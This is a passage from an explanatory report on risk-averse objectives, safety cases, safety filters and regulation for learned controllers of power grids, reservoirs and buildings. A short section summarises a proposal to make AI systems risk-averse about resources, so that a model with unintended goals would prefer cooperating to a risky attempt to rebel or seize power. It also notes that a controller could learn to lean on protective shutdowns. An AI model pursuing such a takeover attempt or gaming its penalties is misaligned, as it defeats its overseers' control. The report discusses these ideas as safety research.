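| Cap on yearly curtailment | +2.6% | −22% | −9.5% | −68% |
| Cap on share of hours | +1.7% | −22% | −6.9% | −48% |
| No two hours in a row | +4.1% | −17% | −9.0% | −75% |
| No three hours in a row | +1.5% | −7% | −2.6% | −22% |

In the later years, all four limits reduced both cost and curtailment. The risk-neutral plan curtailed about 300 gigawatt-hours a year up to 2020 and almost 1,100 a year afterwards. With shortages that common, the fuel burned as a precaution cost less than the curtailment it prevented.

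A cautious plan can therefore be cheaper when conditions change. But the model underestimated curtailment even for the years it was fitted to. The yearly cap was supposed to hold expected curtailment to 43.8 gigawatt-hours, but in the test, curtailment under this plan averaged 237 gigawatt-hours a year up to 2020 and stayed below the cap in only one of the 17 years. One likely reason is that the model has only four levels of net demand, so it misses the peaks within the highest level. The limits may have compensated for a poor model, and a better model might have delivered part of the gain without any risk aversion.

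A weak baseline can also hide the average performance lost to caution. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained a program to relieve overloads by changing a simulated grid's connections. A neural network predicts how heavily loaded the busiest line will be after each possible action, and the program considers only the actions with the lowest predictions. On a grid with 36 substations, the program scored 24% better on average than PPO, a risk-neutral algorithm. However, PPO had to choose among almost 67,000 actions, while the program considered only 512 at a time. This easier search probably explains much of the improvement, since the method does not penalise the spread or the tail of the total cost.

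### Preparing early

Microgrids are small local networks that can generate some of their own power. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates three of them, each with a small gas turbine, solar panels, a battery and homes to supply. Together they can import at most 900 kilowatts from the main grid. If they need more, some homes lose power, at a penalty of 10 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

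A learned controller in each microgrid sets the battery and the turbine. During training, a shared critic estimates the distribution of the group's results and scores each state by the CVaR of that distribution. Compared with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several controllers, the CVaR method cut the CVaR of load shedding by 85%, from 471 to 69 kilowatt-hours a week, and raised the average cost by 2.7%. Another version, whose controllers also share a memory, gave almost the same protection and raised the average cost by 1.8%.

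Protection was cheap because the shortages were easy to anticipate. Demand peaks in the evening, when solar output falls, and each turbine can raise its output by only 100 kilowatts an hour. The cautious controllers charged the batteries and ran the turbines harder before the peak. With CVaR at 50% instead of 90%, one controller saved money by reducing its turbine's output in the afternoon, but then could not raise it fast enough to meet the evening peak.

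The evidence for these figures is thin. The data cover three months, and the researchers reduced 1,000 generated scenarios to 20 for training and 20 for testing by grouping similar ones, which tends to smooth out the extremes. If the test scenarios are weighted equally, the worst 10% consists of two scenarios. Both sets also appear to come from the same ten weeks of data, and the results do not show how much performance varies between training runs.

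The paper's convergence proof gives another reason for doubt, because the policy it describes would be risk-neutral. The proof treats the critic as a baseline, a reference level that leaves the average update unchanged, and concludes that training reaches a local optimum of the expected return. In practice, the program also substitutes the critic's estimates for later costs, which can make the policy cautious, but the proof does not cover this effect.

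*Dispatch-Embedded Long-Term Tail Risk Assessment and Mitigation via CVaR* (Kang and Liu, 2026) studies a seasonal store, which can shift energy by months rather than the few hours typical of batteries. The study uses a 39-node test grid and 200 simulated years based on 30 years of German weather and demand. A long-term plan sets how full the store should be in each hour. A short-term program is designed to follow this plan while minimising costs over the next four hours.

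For each hour of the year, Kang and Liu calculate the 80% CVaR of the cost of emergency power, which is the average over the worst 40 of the 200 years. They treat an hour as high-risk if this average exceeds $200,000, the cost of a 200-megawatt shortage at their price. In the high-risk hours, the short-term program had drawn the store below its planned level, so under their method the plan should allow for more discharge then.

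Kang and Liu report this recommendation but not the costs or shortages after the change, and they call the study preliminary. The change could just move the shortage to another day. The store can run at full output for only about 25 hours from its starting level, and it needs about two megawatt-hours of charging for each one it delivers. If it empties on the first windless day, it cannot help on the second, and a CVaR calculated separately for each hour cannot capture this link.

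Khojaste and colleagues also planned a hydropower reservoir, using New Zealand's Waitaki catchment. Their more risk-averse plans burn fuel while the reservoir is still fairly full, which saves water for later. The paper doesn't report costs or shortages for these plans, so the cost of this protection is unknown. At high water levels in the wet months, a small change in the level can cause a large change in the split between water and fuel. Khojaste and colleagues suspect a numerical problem. Another possible cause is that shortages are so unlikely in those states that the options have nearly the same CVaR.

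Protecting against the worst hours may also do little to reduce costs in the worst year. In the wind study, the most expensive year cost 16,151 under the risk-neutral plan and 16,179 under the 90% CVaR plan. An owner worried about a single very expensive year would have paid 11% more on average for no benefit. The cap on yearly curtailment brought the most expensive year down to 14,746, at almost no extra average cost.

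### When a stronger setting changes little

A risk-averse objective can help only if the controller has useful actions to choose from. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) describes two stormwater tanks joined by an automated valve. The valve can restrict the flow between the tanks, but only gravity moves the water. Over a million simulated runs, switching from a risk-neutral policy to a nearly worst-case one lowered the average cost of the worst 1% of runs by only about 0.02 and the overall mean by about 0.01. An exact risk-neutral optimum would already have the lowest possible mean, so the optimisation must have been approximate or aimed at a slightly different cost.

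A pump gives the controller more influence over the water, but the benefit still depends on where the system starts. In Smith and Chapman's two-tank system, raising θ in the exponential criterion barely changed the mean or variance of the overflow when both tanks started at 2 feet. When the second tank started at 5 feet, both rose. At 5.5 feet, the mean rose with θ, while the variance fell at first and then rose at higher settings. *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Chapman, 2022) lists getting a consistent trade-off from this criterion as an open challenge.

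With CVaR, Smith and Chapman found a consistent trade-off between a policy's VaR and its expected excess above VaR. They measured both at the level for which they had optimised that policy. They acknowledge that raising the level raises VaR and lowers the expected excess even if the policy stays the same, so part of the trade-off comes from the change in level. To find out how much protection a policy provides, an engineer has to score every policy at the same level.

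### Handing over when the model is unsure

Learned controllers have run real cooling equipment, as in the DeepMind and Google trials, but the figures below for how much extra caution reduces average performance come only from simulation.

Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, built a controller called CLUE for heating and cooling. It uses a statistical model that predicts the next temperature along with a standard deviation, which is large in situations where the model has little data. Every 15 minutes, CLUE takes these steps:

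1. It generates 1,000 possible plans for the next 20 steps.
2. It discards every plan whose first action has too uncertain a result.
3. It scores the remaining plans on comfort and energy, with a small penalty for uncertainty at later steps, and favours those with the best scores.
4. If no plans remain, the building's ordinary rule-based controller takes over.

In simulations of a five-zone office in three US cities, CLUE reduced comfort violations by 12% on average compared with earlier learned controllers and used a similar amount of energy.

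In Pittsburgh, tightening the threshold for discarding plans raised energy use by 0.9%, from about 1,124 to 1,134 kilowatt-hours, and cut violations by about 14%. The paper gives the violation rates as 0.11% and 0.095%, but over the two test months that difference would be less than one 15-minute step. The figures are more likely fractions, meaning 11% and 9.5% of the time.

Many of CLUE's warnings were false alarms. In Tucson in July, it flagged almost every prediction that was wrong by more than 1 °C, but only 4% of its warnings were correct. On one winter day, the ordinary controller took over for 26 of 85 steps, and two of those steps prevented 135 minutes of discomfort. A more accurate measure of uncertainty could give the same protection with fewer handovers.

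Ding and colleagues searched for the best threshold on the same simulated building they used for testing, which may make the results look better than they should. They also counted violations without reporting how hot or cold the worst hour was. Smith and Chapman note that an office can close if its cooling fails. Closing is harder for a data centre, so its operator would need to know the worst temperatures too.

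### Choosing λ, k or α

The table lists the measured trade-offs. Bad outcomes are curtailed energy for the gas plants, the CVaR of load shedding for the microgrids and comfort violations for the office, so only rows for the same system are directly comparable.

| System | Baseline | Risk setting | Average cost | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants backing up wind (Khojaste and colleagues) | Risk-neutral plan | Yearly cap | +0.1% | −42% |
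| Gas plants backing up wind | Risk-neutral plan | CVaR at 90% | +10.9% | −61% |
| Gas plants backing up wind | Risk-neutral plan | CVaR at 99% | +34.9% | −85% |
| Three microgrids (Zhang and colleagues) | MAPPO | CVaR at 50%, shared memory | +1.4% | −65% |
| Three microgrids | MAPPO | CVaR at 90%, shared memory | +1.8% | −85% |
| Three microgrids | MAPPO | CVaR at 90%, no shared memory | +2.7% | −85% |
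| Office in Pittsburgh (Ding and colleagues) | Loosest threshold | Tightest threshold | +0.9% (energy) | −14% |

An operator can keep buying protection until the next step costs more than it is worth. For the gas plants, the cost of further protection rises steeply after the yearly cap, while for the microgrids it barely changes between the two steps measured. Going from MAPPO to CVaR at 50% costs 7.9 yuan for each kilowatt-hour reduction in the CVaR of load shedding, and going from 50% to 90% costs 8.0 yuan, assuming that all the risk figures average over the same share of scenarios. The first step also includes the benefit of the shared memory, so risk aversion alone may have cost more than 7.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

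Cutting CVaR by 1 kilowatt-hour is also worth less than cutting expected load shedding by 1 kilowatt-hour. If homes lose power only in the worst tenth of weeks, it cuts expected load shedding by 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so the operator pays about 80 yuan for each kilowatt-hour of expected load shedding avoided.

The same reasoning gives values for k and λ. On a smooth curve, minimising E[C] + k·σ selects the point where cutting σ by one more euro would add k euros to the average cost. Near that point, the variance penalty with the same effect is

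λ = k / (2σ).

Suppose the standard deviation of cost, σ, is €5 million, and the operator would pay €100,000 more on average to reduce it by €200,000. Then the weight on standard deviation, k, is 0.5, and the equivalent weight on variance, λ, is k/(2σ), or 0.05 per million euros. If σ later doubles, the same λ has the effect of k = 1, so the operator has to recalculate λ to keep the original trade-off.

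Operators should choose the setting using one set of years and measure its cost on another. The yearly cap appeared to cost 2.6% based on 2006 to 2020 alone, but it saved 9.5% over the next three years.

An existing safety standard can be a starting point for choosing α. Smith and Chapman point out that stormwater rules often require adequate performance in a 10-year and a 100-year storm, which have yearly probabilities of 10% and 1%. These match α = 90% and α = 99% only if C covers a whole year. If C covers a single storm and a year has ten independent storms, an event with a yearly probability of 1% has a probability of about 0.1% per storm, so the matching α is 99.9%.

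## What a risk-sensitive objective adds to a safety case

An operator who has chosen α still has to convince others, such as a regulator or an insurer, that the controller is safe. In many industries, operators do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A risk-sensitive objective can support that argument by documenting what the designers were trying to achieve and defining a quantity for testers to measure, but it does not show that the trained controller achieves what the designers intended.

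### From research idea to safety argument

Early work on risk-sensitive objectives in AI safety was about building safer learners. Javier García and Fernando Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups in their 2015 survey. Some methods change what the program optimises, for example to the worst case or to a risk-sensitive criterion. Others restrict how the program explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed the same methods as ways to stop a learning agent from doing something catastrophic while it explores. One option it listed was to penalise variance in the agent's performance.

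Neither work explained how an outsider could check that the finished system was safe. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety argument for this purpose. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in its environment. The supporting claims are that the system is in a safe configuration, that it stays safe when learning changes its behaviour, and that it can otherwise move safely into a restricted fail-safe state.

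Bragg and Habli make the choice of reward and cost central to this argument. If the cost is "overly-protective", there may be little benefit in using reinforcement learning, and if it is too liberal, the risk may rise significantly. The benefit can shrink quickly. For example, planning for CVaR at 99% raised the average cost of the gas plants that back up offshore wind by 35%. Bragg and Habli add that excessive constraints can even reduce safety, because they may prevent the system from learning a safer way to operate.

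The paper gives the structure of the argument and leaves the evidence for later work. It also assumes that the system keeps learning in service. A utility can avoid the difficulty of continued learning by freezing the policy after training, but the policy's test results then become less relevant as the grid changes.

### The reward function in AMLAS-RL

A more detailed procedure comes from Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They adapted AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and called the result AMLAS-RL. It has six stages:

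1. Engineers set the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. They translate these into requirements for the learner and note which ones conflict with its task.
3. They write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Developers design the reward function, train the policy and log their choices.
5. A separate team tests the policy, using a plan that the developers have not seen.
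6. Engineers install the policy in the full system and record its failures.

The reward function enters the safety case at stage 4, although engineers ask at stage 2 whether they can encode each requirement. At stage 5, the verifiers must check more than the reward, because a policy can earn a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues mention minimising the variance of returns as a way to make learning safer, but their worked example uses an ordinary average.

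In the example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The reward increases as the vehicle approaches its goal, and falls by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. The penalty is the same for the 21st step in an unsafe zone as for the first, so the objective does not include the 20-step limit.

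The printed formulas also contain two mistakes. One subtracts a negative cost, which would reward collisions. The other swaps the codes for a collision and an arrival, which would require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. These are probably typos, since the trained vehicle collided fairly rarely, but they are a good reason to have someone outside the development team check a logged objective.

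| | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 in any mission | at most 10% |
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appears to pass the general test, but it fails two of the three requirements when it starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3.

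The results look weaker once sampling error is included. The 27 collisions in 500 random starts put the collision probability below 7.4% with 95% confidence, which is within the 10% limit. The 19 collisions in 250 starts near the obstacle give an upper bound of 11%, so this test does not establish that the vehicle meets the limit there. The success rate of 60.8% has a lower bound of about 57%, which is below the required rate.

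The figures for unsafe zones have a different problem because they are averages, while the requirement applies to every mission. The average could be 15.5 steps even if 70% of missions exceeded 20. To check the requirement, the verifiers would need to report the share of missions over the limit, and preferably also the average time spent in unsafe zones across the worst missions. This second figure is a CVaR, which a team can use in testing even if it trains with a risk-neutral objective.

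### A short safety case for a grid controller

Suppose a learned controller sets the output of generators and the charging of batteries in one region. Its designers minimise the average cost plus a weight times the 99% CVaR of unserved energy, the energy that customers wanted but did not receive. The top claim of the safety case is that the controller keeps the risk of large outages acceptably low in this region, under a stated range of weather and demand. That claim depends on several others:

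| Claim | What the objective contributes | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The designers took rare, large outages seriously | The logged formula, α and the weight | An outside review of the formula and of the reasons for α |
| The trained policy avoids risky situations | A reason to expect it | Tests on new scenarios, including deliberately difficult ones |
| The CVaR of unserved energy is below the limit | The quantity to test | A statistical bound from the tests |
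| The simulator resembles the real grid | Nothing | Operating records, past incidents and a trial in which the controller only gives advice |
| Staff will notice when conditions change | Predicted quantiles to compare with results | Alarms with tested thresholds |
| A controller failure will not black out the region | Nothing | Independent protection, a fallback controller and drills |

The objective directly supports only the claim about design intent. It makes the claim about the policy's behaviour more plausible, but training can fall short of the objective. In the robot experiment by Enwerem and colleagues, for instance, a CVaR penalty did not change the average cost of safety violations.

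For monitoring, Bragg and Habli recommend leading indicators, which are signs before an accident that the system is moving towards danger. Accident statistics arrive too late to give this warning. On a grid, a leading indicator might be a battery that holds less charge than planned as the evening peak approaches.

A controller that predicts the distribution of costs provides another indicator. Unserved energy should exceed its predicted 99% quantile on about one day in 100. If it does so on five or more, the model is probably wrong, because this would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the days were independent. Weather tends to persist for several days, so a real alarm would need a threshold that allows for clusters of bad days.

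The claim about controller failure may become harder to support over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time. A safety case that relies on operators taking over should therefore be updated regularly with evidence that enough trained operators are still available.

### How many test days a bound requires

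The table's third claim needs a number. The formula for CVaR gives an upper bound for any fixed threshold q:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ q + E[max(0, C − q)] / (1 − α).

If no day can cost more than M, the overrun above q is at most M − q. Therefore

CVaR_α(C) ≤ q + (M − q)·P(C > q) / (1 − α).

Testing can bound the missing probability, P(C > q). If C does not exceed q on any of n independent test days, then this probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

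Take C to be a day's unserved energy in megawatt-hours. Suppose the region could lose at most 1,000 in a day, and the testers set q at 10 before they start. They simulate 30,000 new days, and no day exceeds 10. The probability of exceeding 10 is then below 0.0001, and the 99% CVaR is at most

10 + 990 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 19.9.

The bound depends heavily on the number of test days:

| Test days, none above 10 MWh | Upper bound on the 99% CVaR |
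|---|---|
| 365 | 824 MWh |
| 3,000 | 109 MWh |
| 30,000 | 19.9 MWh |
| 300,000 | 11.0 MWh |

A year of real operation without a serious outage provides very little evidence about the tail. Neighboring days also resemble each other, so a year contains less information than 365 independent days. Simulation can supply enough days, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated grid rather than the real one.

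One bad day among the 30,000 would raise the bound from 19.9 to about 26. The maximum loss affects the bound even more. If engineers discovered that a day's outage could reach 10,000 megawatt-hours, the bound would rise to 110 with the same test results. The testers must also keep the policy fixed and choose q before seeing the results.

This calculation does not use the training objective, so a risk-neutral controller with the same clean record would receive the same bound. Risk-averse training helps by making a clean record more likely. An assessor could also give the design some credit in advance, using a Bayesian method that combines prior beliefs with test results. But to justify the prior, the assessor would need to know how well similar controllers have performed in service, and learned grid controllers have little service history.

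### Why safety standards give the controller little credit

A safety engineer might object that the controller's objective hardly matters, because a well-designed plant should remain safe when its controller fails. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, usually takes this approach. Its general international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants. Power grids have their own rules for protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, but they also keep protection separate from ordinary control.

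The standards strictly limit the credit given to an ordinary control system that was not developed to safety standards. Engineers may not assume that such a system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Under IEC 61511, if they count it as a layer of protection, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. IEC 61508 also lists using AI to correct faults in safety functions as not recommended at the three higher of its four safety levels.

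Suppose a water company will accept one tank overflow in 10,000 years. It has to assume 0.088 dangerous controller failures a year, so the separate protection may fail at most once in about every 880 times it has to act. If a risk-sensitive objective reduced the controller's dangerous failures to one in 100 years, actual overflows would fall to about one in 88,000 years, but the company would still have to use 0.088 in its calculation and could not claim the improvement.

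This rule is needed even for a good controller, because the same fault can both cause the danger and disable the controller's own precautions. If a level sensor sticks at "nearly empty", a risk-averse controller will keep filling the tank because its calculations show no danger. A separate float switch at the top will still stop the pump, because it works independently of that sensor.

The objection is strongest where a simple device can prevent the harm. But on a grid, protection can have serious consequences. A relay protects a line by disconnecting it, which moves current to other lines and may leave customers without power. A controller that keeps lines away from their limits reduces how often relays disconnect them.

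Independent protection also cannot replace good planning. A relay cannot refill a seasonal energy store that is empty when a windless week begins, or a reservoir that a controller has drained before a drought. The controller's objective may be one of the main safeguards against shortages like these, so a safety case should examine it closely.

The designer also has to include the protection system in the objective. If the penalty for a shutdown is too small, the controller may learn to rely on shutdowns when operation goes badly. The objective should therefore penalize each activation for both the disruption and the chance that the protection fails.

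### Filters that override unsafe actions

Engineers can also enforce safety while the controller is running. A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one. The filter can work with any controller, including a risk-neutral one, and engineers can test it separately.

When the result of an action is uncertain, the designer has to decide what counts as safe. In *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames use a coherent risk measure such as CVaR. With CVaR, their filter requires the margin after the next step, averaged over the worst share of outcomes, to be at least a fixed fraction of the current margin.

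Suppose a reservoir is 10 units below its brim, and tomorrow's inflow will be 2 units with 95% probability or 12 units with 5% probability. The filter requires tomorrow's margin below the brim to be at least 8 units. The reservoir must release 0.5 units if this rule applies to the expected margin, 5 units if it applies to the average margin over the worst 10% of outcomes, and 10 units if it applies to the worst outcome.

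A CVaR filter would therefore raise a proposed release from 3 to 5 but leave a proposed release of 6 unchanged. If the storm came, the reservoir would have a margin of 3 after a release of 5, but would overflow by 1.5 after a release of 0.5.

Singletary and colleagues proved that if the filter can always meet its condition, the margin stays at or above zero when evaluated by applying the risk measure at each step. The reservoir could still overflow, because the average margin over the worst 10% of outcomes can be positive even if a few of those outcomes are floods. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with normally distributed disturbances.

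Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, show how limited a guarantee for a single step can be. If the system remains in a suitable safe region with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each step, the guarantee for K steps is

(1 − δ)^K.

With δ = 0.001 and an action every five minutes, the guaranteed probability is 75% for a day and practically zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would require δ to be about one in 10 million. These probabilities are lower bounds, so the real system may do much better, but a safety case can claim only the guaranteed probability.

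No method can guarantee that the system stays within limits forever if the disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Lederer and colleagues can give a guarantee for an unlimited period if the designer knows a firm bound on the disturbances. Relying on such a bound brings back the problem of worst-case design, because nobody knows how large the largest possible storm is.

A filter may also act too late. If the reservoir's gates in the example above could release only 4 units a day, no available action would meet the CVaR condition, even though the water is still below the brim. A controller with a risk-sensitive objective could have lowered the water several days earlier. Lederer and colleagues address this problem by learning a separate backup policy solely for safety. The filter uses that policy's expected future costs to define a smaller region from which the system can remain safe.

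A good design can therefore use the objective to plan ahead and the filter to catch dangerous actions. Hard limits in an optimiser work much like a filter, since the program rejects any plan that breaks them, but they too depend on the forecasts and the model. Neither a filter nor an optimiser counts as independent protection if it relies on the same sensor as the controller, so the float switch is still necessary.

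### Language-model agents

A safety case for a language-model agent that calls grid software needs additional evidence, because the agent may handle the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time. If an agent handles a request correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 74% chance of getting the request right ten times in a row, although a single test would probably show no problem.

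A utility should therefore repeat each request, vary the wording, and count the test case as a pass only if the agent is right every time.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses "risk-averse" in a different sense. It proposes training AI systems to be cautious about gaining resources for themselves, such as money or computing power. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The purpose is to discourage rebellion, since an AI with goals its developers did not intend would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize much more. Forethought distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, where the risk aversion applies to the score used in training. An AI that is cautious about its own resources could still run a grid without giving special weight to rare blackouts.

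### What official guidance asks for

The main American and European texts on AI in critical infrastructure call for predictable behaviour, testing, human oversight and safe ways to fail, but not for risk-sensitive objectives.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. Its concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. Graceful degradation means that a system loses functions gradually as conditions worsen, instead of failing all at once. One example in the note is an optimiser that degrades gracefully, does so openly and alerts its human supervisors. On a web page updated in April 2026, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*,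 NIST invites people to join a group that will comment on the work. No later draft appears to be public.

A mean-variance objective, or the CVaR of a whole run, can make the controller's actions harder to explain, because the best action may depend on the cost so far. The controller's behaviour is still deterministic if that cost is one of its inputs, but it will seem inconsistent to an operator who sees only the state of the grid.

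In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. None of the four principles covers how a controller should weigh average costs against rare losses.

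The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics and may achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* of the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system leaves predetermined boundaries.

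"Consistent performance" means maintaining accuracy and robustness over time. It does not require a variance penalty, so a provider could meet this requirement with a risk-neutral controller. A small variance of cost would not be enough to satisfy it.

Some grid controllers may fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, also says that the new definition depends on intended purpose.

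This could encourage providers to describe a CVaR term as a way to control costs, since describing it as protection against dangerous blackouts may strengthen the case that the controller is a safety component and falls under the rules. Regulators will have to decide how much weight to give such descriptions when a failure of the controller could harm people whichever description the provider uses.

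The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws will follow on 2 August 2028. The technical standards that should explain how to comply are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
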